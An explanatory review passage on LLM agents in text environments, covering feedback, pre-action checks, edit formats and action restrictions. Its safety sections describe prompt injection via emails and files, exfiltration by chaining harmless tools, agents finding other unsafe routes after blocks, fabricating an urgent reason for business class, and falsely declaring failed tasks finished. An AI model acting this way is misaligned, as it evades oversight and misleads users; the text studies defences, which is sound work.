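Wang and colleagues also gave some models a complete description of the environment, so the models no longer had to explore. Success on tool use rose for every model size tested, by up to 27.6 points (from 56.4% to 84.0% for Qwen2.5-72B). Success on implicit collaboration fell for every size, by up to 22.9 points (from 65.4% to 42.5% for the same model). DeepSeek-V3's success on implicit collaboration fell by 9.0 points.

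Their explanation is that the two kinds of task are hard for different reasons. Much of the work in a tool task is finding the tool, and a complete description gives its location. In the ordinary version, failing to find the tool was the most common cause of failure in these tasks, at 31.2%. In a collaboration task, the agent has to notice that an object weighs more than it can lift, but a complete description lists that fact among the properties of every object in the scene, and an average scene has 43 objects.

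This is plausible, but the simulator's rules may also contribute. In one of the published examples, two agents that can each carry 9 kg have to move a 100 kg sequencing machine, and the simulator lets them lift it together. A model that compared the numbers could conclude that even two agents aren't enough. A description that included every weight and limit might lead more models to that conclusion.

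The largest change in each direction came from Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so newer models may be less sensitive. Based on these results, it seems better for now to tell an agent where things are from the start, and to show it an object's weight only when it is about to lift the object.

### Whether the last action worked

*ReAct* (2022) introduced alternating between reasoning and acting, with an observation after each action. In ALFWorld, its best run completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best run of a version that acted without written reasoning. Both versions received observations, so the difference measures the value of reasoning about them, not the value of having them.

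*Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) attributes the 71% to Google's PaLM-540B and gives 78.4% for a version of GPT-3, but mentions difficulty reproducing these results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct helped when engineers could write examples that closely matched each task, which takes a lot of work in an environment with many kinds of task.

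Inner Monologue, a robot planner from the same year as *ReAct*, added feedback to the language model's prompt, such as whether a skill had succeeded. This feedback lets the planner react after trying a skill, whereas SayCan's value functions estimate the chance of success beforehand. Dagan and colleagues group Inner Monologue with methods that encourage a model to correct itself.

Agents often fail even when they receive feedback after every action. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, ReAct with Qwen3-235B completed 96% of simple pick-and-place tasks in ALFWorld but only 38% of tasks that involved cooling an object, and it averaged 61%. The paper's own planning method averaged 97% with the same language model, so the model was capable of choosing the right actions.

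One reason is that models don't always act on error messages. In the task with the 100 kg machine, Qwen2.5-7B had one agent try to lift it alone. The simulator replied that the object exceeded the 9 kg limit. The model repeated the command on the next turn, got the same reply, and soon afterwards declared the task finished. In the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to send both agents to the machine and was told that they had to go to the main lab floor first. One agent was already there, and the model sent the other there on the next turn. These are single runs, but the trained ALFWorld agents in the previous section also tended to ignore reports of failure.

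### Penalising repeated observations

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to react to such reports. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, added a small penalty to the reward in ALFWorld:

penalty = γ if the new observation has already occurred in this attempt, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty for a repeated observation, γ, is one-fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeats cancel about half of that reward. All failed commands in ALFWorld get the same reply, so γ applies only from the second failure in an attempt. The agent can therefore still try an uncertain command once without penalty. The penalty has to be small because some useful steps also repeat an observation, such as going back to a garbage can that looks the same as before.

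The table shows two comparisons in familiar rooms, both using Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first, the agent with the penalty learned with PPO, while the other agent learned with GiGPO. In the second, both agents learned with PPO for just 100 updates and differed only in the penalty.

| | GiGPO | PPO with penalty | PPO, 100 updates | PPO with penalty, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89.1% | 95.3% | 39.1% | 57.8% |
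| Moves to places already visited | 31.5% | 18.9% | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Target object found | 91.4% | 96.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Actions with preconditions met | 98.0% | 97.4% | 68.0% | 82.4% |

In the first comparison, the penalised agent completed more tasks than GiGPO, although it did not choose admissible actions more often. It searched better, visiting 5.2 different places per attempt instead of 3.7, and took fewer steps. It also made 10 exact repeats of failed commands in 128 attempts, compared with 19 for GiGPO. The gap in success was larger in unfamiliar rooms, where the penalised agent completed 94.5% of tasks and GiGPO completed 82.8%.

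The second comparison is better evidence about the penalty itself, although it used one training run per version. In this comparison, the penalty helped the agent learn preconditions. The first comparison probably showed no improvement because the agent already met preconditions 98% of the time and had little room to improve. These agents trained with verl-agent, which normally shows the list of admissible actions, so they may have learned to follow the list as well as to use feedback.

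### Checking an action just before it runs

Feedback comes too late if an action can't be undone. Suppose someone asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, and the shopping cart already contains three other things. If the agent places the order without checking the cart, it will buy those too.

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, put a check before every action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. Actions that only read information run as usual. The check works as follows:

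1. The main agent proposes an action.
2. The software pauses it and gives the proposal, the task and the history to a second agent, which runs on a language model too.
3. The second agent looks through the history for facts that conflict with the proposal. It can also make new requests that only read information, such as opening the cart.
4. It approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent receives the evidence and proposes again.

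The second agent is instructed to approve an action if it can't decide, and after a set number of rejections the software runs the action anyway. In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a short report before each action instead of giving a verdict. The report covers the agent's location, what it is carrying and where it hasn't looked yet, and the main agent then chooses again.

The table compares *ACCORD* with ReAct. AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps from the previous section, has a normal set of tasks and a harder one.

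| Test | Model | ReAct | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, harder | GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| AppWorld, harder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| AppWorld, harder | Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7% | 88.1% |

The check accounts for only part of these gains, because *ACCORD* also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt to explore before starting and to inspect contents instead of guessing. On the harder AppWorld tasks, these instructions raised GPT-5-mini's success from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the check added another 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the check added 6.0. On ALFWorld, each model completed eight more tasks out of 109, so chance may account for some of the gains there.

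More information didn't always help. The instruction to explore first, used alone, slightly lowered success on the normal AppWorld tasks, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that many other steps come between finding the relevant facts and acting on them. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own proposed action without new observations, also lowered GPT-5-mini's success, to 60.1% on these tasks and 62.4% in ALFWorld. The model often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment.

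The main drawback of *ACCORD* is extra work. By the tenth change in a normal AppWorld task, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 40.2 read requests with it, compared with 24.3 without it. Each proposed change also needs at least one more call to a language model.

### Actions that carry their own check

The format of an action can sometimes provide a check without another model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with 640 edits to Python files. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line at the top before the edit runs. The edit then replaces the wrong lines and reports success. In the test, a shift of one line caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1% of the files.

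An agent can instead specify an edit by quoting the text to replace. The software rejects the edit unless the quotation matches exactly one passage in the current file. The quotation therefore acts as a precondition based on the agent's last observation. ALFWorld's "take apple 1 from countertop 1" is similar because it names both the object and its expected place. The command fails if the apple has moved, whereas "take the third object" might pick up something else.

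Althoubi changed the files in several ways, including their indentation, and counted how often each format succeeded or silently changed the wrong place:

| How the edit finds its place | Succeeded | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Requiring an exact quotation was safe but rejected most of the edits. After a rejection, the agent can read the file again and retry, which usually takes less work than finding a hidden error later. Accepting the closest match worked far more often, but it was silently wrong 39.3% of the time when an edit had several parts, with less quoted text for each. A stricter version, which accepts a close match only if it is clearly better than the next one, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It succeeded on 51%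 of the altered single-part edits, compared with 98% for the closest match.

Software can check terminal commands in a similar way. Althoubi's software tests whether a command has valid syntax, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, taking about 2.6 milliseconds per command. All the false alarms came from options that the software failed to find in the help text. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, but that share depends on the test's mix of errors, since Althoubi included equal numbers of four kinds.

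The invalid commands and shifted files were artificial. In a small sample from a Claude model, all 42 commands and 9 edits were valid, so the test shows how bad each format can be when something changes but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The checks also have no information about an action's purpose, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder would pass.

### Errors that remain

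For AppWorld, Jiang and colleagues sorted failures into seven categories. The table applies them to the task of heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can.

| Error | Apple example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | plans to use an apple without finding one | looking before planning |
| Assumed a name or value | writes "oven 1" for the microwave | reading the object's name |
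| Overlooked a fact | saw the apple earlier but searches elsewhere | a reminder before acting |
| Faulty reasoning | throws the apple away before heating it | better planning |
| Wrong command | uses "examine" to heat the apple | an error message or a list of commands |
| Misread the task | heats a potato | checking the action against the instruction |
| Gave up or ran out of steps | stops with cabinets still unopened | a record of places not yet searched |

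Among 30 failed AppWorld attempts by GPT-5-mini, the main cause was a fact the agent hadn't obtained in 11, a fact it had overlooked in 10, and one of the other four categories in 9. In ALFWorld, the figures were 8, 20 and 2. The ALFWorld count of overlooked facts is probably too high, because the script that assigned the categories counted an attempt as an overlooked fact whenever the agent saw enough target objects but didn't pick up, treat or deliver them. Some of those agents may have known what to do but written the command incorrectly.

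A model can also choose wrongly when its latest observation contains every relevant fact. In one *GroundAct* task, Qwen2.5-7B had to move the heaviest black item. The observation listed the colour and weight of all three candidates, but the model picked a silver one that was lighter than the correct item.

Observations of the current state don't necessarily include the rules of the environment. The text version of *Plancraft* describes every slot exactly at each step, yet Llama 3.3 70B completed only 26% of the tasks when it could write out its reasoning. It lacked information about which ingredients to combine and where to put them, and it completed 67% when it could also look up recipes.

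An agent may also have to work out that no sequence of actions will succeed. Dagan and colleagues removed essential ingredients from some tasks and let models declare a task impossible. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 at identifying these tasks with recipes available and 0.45 without them, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false claims. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B often gave up too soon, and its success on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12% when it could declare a task impossible.

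## Does restricting the actions make an agent safe?

When ordinary software enforces a list of allowed actions, the environment never carries out an action outside the list, even if the model is confused, badly trained or following an attacker's instructions. This guarantee holds only if the software controls every route to the environment and the agent cannot edit the program that checks its commands.

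Restricting an agent to listed actions doesn't guarantee that it will choose the right one. An agent limited to ALFWorld's admissible actions can't use an oven that doesn't exist, but it can still throw the apple away without heating it.

### Instructions hidden in data

The guarantee is most useful against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such instructions can always make a language model follow them, and describes six designs that limit what the model can do when that happens.

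In the strictest design, the *action-selector pattern*, the model reads a request and picks from a few predefined actions, but never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the password settings, or point to the payment settings. If a product description in that order contained the text "refund every order this year", the model would not read it, and the chatbot would have no refund action to take.

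The pattern needs both protections. The list limits what an attack can achieve, and the lack of feedback keeps the model from reading text hidden in the results, which might otherwise steer it to the wrong item on the list. The customer's own message still reaches the model, so a customer who pastes in malicious text can affect which of the three actions it picks.

This restriction makes an agent much less useful. An action selector couldn't do the apple task, because it would never find out where the apple is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that should find all tax-related PDFs and move them into one folder. With fixed commands, a programmer would have to write the code that recognises a tax document, which is the job the language model was supposed to do. In another version, the software compares each request with a list of expected ones and rejects any that are too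 different, so it also refuses reasonable requests that the developers didn't foresee.

A looser design, *plan-then-execute*, has the model commit to its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change the email's contents. The model also can't revise its plan when it finds something unexpected.

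### Harmless steps that combine into harm

A list of allowed actions normally treats each action separately. Reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but an agent that does one and then the other can leak the file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent restricted to two ordinary commands, for finding and moving files. Hidden instructions could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

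The remedy is a rule about sequences. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, can express one as

G (read_private → G ¬send_message),

where G means "at every point from now on" and ¬ means "not". Once the agent has read a private file, the software removes the message command from its list. The list then depends on the agent's history as well as on the current state.

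*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules on tool calls. In one example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a shop's policy requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. In a test with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent follows a policy, the agent looked up the order immediately and revealed its details.

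Agent-C's rule for this case covers the tool `get_order_details`. Before calling it, the agent must have looked up the customer by email, and three conditions must hold: the lookup found someone, that person owns the order, and the order exists. In general, a "before" rule has the form

for every call to P at time t that meets condition φ₁, there is an earlier call to P′ that meets condition φ₂.

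The conditions can refer to the arguments of both calls, the result of the earlier one, and facts from the shop's database. The software enforces the rules as the model writes:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the software reads its name and arguments.
2. The software looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of past calls. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks whether the record can still satisfy every rule.
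4. If it can, the call runs. If not, the software discards the call and the model tries again.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the software puts an error message in the prompt and runs nothing.

With an open-weight model, the software can go back to the start of the tool's name and lower the probability of the rejected choice. Commercial models rarely expose these probabilities, so the software requests a whole new response instead.

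Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 ordinary retail tasks and on 17 in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. "Harm" means the agent broke the policy and carried out the attack.

| Model | Agent-C | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Harm under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
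| GPT-5 | no | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The 100% figures are close to automatic, because the test measures compliance with the same policy that the software enforces. The task completion rates are more informative. All three agents completed more tasks with the rules enforced, probably because a rejected call leads the model to do the step it had skipped. The gains for the two commercial models were small. On 50 airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 42.0% to 43.5%. Tasks with Qwen3-32B also took 44% longer.

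Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a tool call, it still satisfies them afterwards. The proof assumes that the tools report their state correctly and that nothing else changes that state in the meantime. The guarantee is weaker for actions the agent must take later. A rule may require the agent to close every file it opens, but if the agent stops early, the software can only mark the session as ended in error.

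Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule about the order of actions can block something the user wants. For example, if an agent can't send any message after reading a private file, it can't email a tax return to the user's accountant, even when the user asks it to. Other rules depend on the model's understanding of the conversation. When the policy requires the customer's consent, Agent-C records it through a special tool. If the model decides when to call that tool, it could record consent that the customer never gave.

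### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent blocked from taking one unsafe action may try another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and checks for language-model agents. In one study, also on τ-bench, the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

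A 94% block rate offers less protection than it seems to if the agent keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting through, at least one of ten will succeed with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. Agent-C's better results may come partly from rules without such gaps. But Dantas and colleagues stress that the low completion rate comes from a single study, and they expect further research to change most of the field's figures substantially.

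An agent may also get stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often keep repeating a blocked call when nothing tells them what to do instead. Their system adds advice when it blocks a call. In one example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago first, the software blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the exact call that checks the distance.

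Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. In a test on business operations, MENTOR raised the share of solved tasks from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 64% to 72% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a retail test, the shares rose from 21% to 40% and from 23% to 26% respectively, so both agents still failed most tasks at least once. MENTOR's rules may also be wrong, because a language model, Claude Opus 5, translated them from the manuals. A second model, which interprets requests and any tool results written in ordinary language, can also make mistakes.

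### An allowed command with a harmful argument

Sending email may be an allowed action, but much of the danger lies in the address and the text. Kamath and colleagues describe a customer who paid by credit card but wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to make the PayPal refund.

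Agent-C stops this by checking the argument's value. It allows the refund only if the payment method matches the one in the order's record or has a name containing "gift_card". The second condition is looser than the policy because it doesn't check whose gift card it is. Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would pass.

The permitted value of an argument may also depend on a fact that the agent could make up. MENTOR's travel manual allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available, and Anand and colleagues saw agents make up an urgent reason. MENTOR therefore has a separate model extract the reason from the user's request before the agent acts. If the request gives no reason, the software blocks business class and suggests economy.

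These checks work when someone can say in advance which values are acceptable. No simple rule can do this for the text of an email, so a designer can instead control where the text comes from. In the *dual LLM pattern*, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, the model that has tools never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead and might look for an email address in a document. The software stores the address under a label, and the first model can use the label in a command without reading the address.

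Hidden instructions then can't reach the model that has the tools, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a malicious document could supply the attacker's address. The protection is much stronger if the second model can answer only yes or no. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices, a separate copy of the model can decide whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file might be wrongly counted as one, but it can't affect the decisions about other files. For a task such as drafting a reply, a yes-or-no answer isn't enough, and an attacker might get the model to hide private data in the draft as invisible characters.

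A user who has to confirm every email could miss those characters too, and people who approve many requests get tired and stop checking carefully. A second model can look for problems instead, as in ACCORD, but it can also make mistakes.

### Lists without a way to stop

An enforced list of actions can make an agent less safe if every action on it is bad. Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat soup in a metal can, and the robot's only commands are to heat, move and throw away objects. It can't refuse or suggest a bowl, so scoring and token masking, described earlier, would make it choose one of the three.

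The PayPal refund case ended well partly because τ-bench lets the agent pass a customer on to a human employee, which the agent did after Agent-C blocked the refund. If its only tools had been for refunds and cancellations, the agent might have tried something else that the customer hadn't asked for.

The obvious remedy is to put a stop command on every list. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) requires one in every state. If the agent starts in a safe state, a list containing only the stop command would meet any safety limit, but the agent could do nothing. The method therefore removes other actions one at a time until the estimated risk is low enough. It starts with those whose removal adds the most safety for the least loss of freedom, so actions the task never needs go first.

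Stopping isn't always safe, though. A robot that halts halfway through cooking leaves the stove on. A strict safety check can also prevent an agent from repairing damage. If two power lines are overloaded and the check accepts only actions that leave the whole grid safe, the agent can't fix one line and then the other. *SiLR* (2026) simulates each proposed action on a power grid and compares the violations line by line, so it can accept a partial repair.

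Some systems deliberately make it hard for the agent to stop. MENTOR blocks the command that ends a session until the agent has made the required booking or reached a limit on the number of calls. This helps with agents that give up too soon. But if the manual forbids flying and the trains are full, the agent has no permitted booking to make and has to keep making calls until it reaches the limit.

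A model may fail to stop even when stopping is an option. The small models that Lee tested with masked tool calls often picked an unsuitable tool when they could have answered "None".

### Shielding: removing actions before it is too late

An action can be harmless when taken but make a later accident unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. *Shielding* removes every action after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to reinforcement learning.

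Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and has to leave it in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. To be safe, the shield has to assume the worst flow in each case:

| Water level | Action | Worst case after three seconds | Allowed |
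|---|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | open the valve | 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 | yes |
| 94 litres | open the valve | 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 | no |
| 4 litres | close the valve | 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 | yes |
| 3 litres | close the valve | 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 | no |

For more complicated rules, software computes the shield as a game between the agent and the environment:

1. It starts with the set of all states that break no rule.
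2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead out of the set if the environment behaves as badly as the model allows.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes. The remaining set is called W.

The list for state s is then

A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state after a is in W}.

The game for the water tank has only 602 states. Every state in W has at least one action that keeps the agent in W, so an agent that starts there always has an allowed action. The shield removes only actions that could lead to a violation under some behaviour of the environment consistent with the model.

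The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement resembles the silent repair described earlier, except that the new action is safe according to the model. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, even if it is penalized for choosing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

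The guarantee holds only if the agent starts in W, the shield receives correct observations, the safety rule covers what people care about, and the model includes everything the environment can do. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres per second, the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction treats any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield allows every action.

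An accurate model is the hardest condition to meet. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom know how the environment behaves. Their shield uses a range of probabilities for each outcome and ensures that the rule holds with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case within those ranges. Software can estimate the ranges from experience, but the guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong.

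Nobody has a complete model of a kitchen or an inbox. MENTOR can use the same kind of game because its model is very coarse. For example, the model reduces the distance check to whether the result is below 500 km, the distance under which the manual forbids flying. Agent-C's solver checks only whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, which is easier than what a shield checks, so it can allow a step after which the agent needs luck to stay within the rules.

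### What is possible and what is permissible

A list of admissible actions includes whatever the environment will carry out, which can include theft and murder. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventures from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally relevant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is from 1 to 3, with theft rated 2 and murder 3.

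The games often reward harm. One gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives none for helping an old man. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote walkthroughs that reach the maximum score with few unnecessary immoral actions, but 17.2% of the rewarded actions in them were immoral. An agent that learns only from the score will therefore learn some immoral actions.

To counter this, Hendrycks and colleagues added a filter to CALM, the agent described earlier that chooses among commands suggested by GPT-2. A separate language model rates how immoral each command sounds, and the software lowers the command's estimated value if the rating is too high:

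Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if the rating of a exceeds a threshold, and Q(c, a) otherwise.

Here c is the context and a is the command. The penalty is large enough to act as a ban in most cases. In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of the harm to others in one attempt.

| Agent | Share of the score reached | Immorality |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.7% | 3.13 |
| CALM with the filter | 3.6% | 1.90 |
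| CALM with the true moral labels | 3.5% | 0.13 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100% | 14.12 |

The filter reduced immorality by 39%, although the text of the paper gives 64%. It barely lowered scores, but these agents made very little progress in the games, so the test reveals little about how much it would lower the score of an agent that could finish them. The filter also uses only the command, so it can't distinguish taking one's own lamp from taking someone else's. The agent with the true labels did much better. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the harm it still caused came from situations that CALM couldn't avoid, so here too the agent sometimes had no good option.

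MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, is an even clearer test because it gives the agent a list of choices in every scene. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and labels show which choices involve deception, killing, seeking power and other harms. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a version of DRRN on ten of the games. They then mixed its choices with those of classifiers that predict harm:

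π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_classifier(a).

With α = 0, the agent follows only what it learned from rewards, and with α = 1, it follows only the classifier. Violations in the table are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The steered agents' figures for killing come from agents steered specifically away from killing.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
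| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on rewards | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained on rewards, with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |

Every action the agent chose was on the list, yet training for reward led to 62% more violations than choosing at random. Steering after training lets a designer change the target without retraining. At full strength, it cut the trained agent's killing by more than two-thirds, but the agent then scored no more than the random one. The penalty during training kept most of the points and removed most of the extra violations, so it looks like the better compromise in these games.

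The same problem arises in a home, even when no one intends harm. Turning on a stove and then leaving the kitchen are both admissible actions, but together they can be dangerous. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of household agents, a monitor that checked actions as they ran reduced unsafe actions by 65%. About a third remained, and the guarantees of such monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

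### Agents with a command line

Many agents now have a *command line*, through which they can run almost any program on a computer. An enforced list still guarantees that the agent can only take listed actions. But the list may have a single entry, "run this command", which accepts any command, so the guarantee no longer rules out much.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that this is a reason to build narrower agents. They think an agent that can do anything is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both it and its defences depend on current kinds of language model. Even without an attacker, an agent with a full command line might delete many files by mistake. Allowing only a few programs may not be enough. The search program `find`, for example, has an option that runs another program on every file it finds.

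Narrow agents can also make economic sense, because many jobs, such as booking trips or handling returns, follow the same manual thousands of times, so a company can pay for the rules once and reuse them. With MENTOR, the open model Gemma 4 solved 72% of the business-operations tasks, while the two commercial models solved 62% and 64% without MENTOR.

The case against fixed restrictions is that they remove much of what makes these agents useful. A coding agent often can't choose its next command until it has the result of the last one, and nobody can list in advance all the commands it will need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own examples support this. They apply the action-selector pattern to only two of their ten applications, and they consider only the dual LLM pattern suitable for a software-engineering agent.

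Rules about named tools also stop being effective once an agent can write its own programs. A rule that protects `get_order_details` doesn't stop a script from reading the same database directly. Writing enough rules to cover such cases would be hard. On one benchmark in Dantas and colleagues' review, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. Agent-C had more success with a narrower task, where rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the retail policy gave Qwen3-8B the same results as handwritten rules.

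For open-ended agents, restricting what a command can affect is probably more practical than restricting which commands the agent can write. A *sandbox* is a closed environment with access only to certain files and network connections. The agent can run any program inside it, but a mistake can't delete files elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes Python code to analyse company databases, and they expect no loss of usefulness. But a sandbox doesn't control what information leaves through permitted channels, so an agent that can read salary records and draw charts for its users can put the salaries in a chart.
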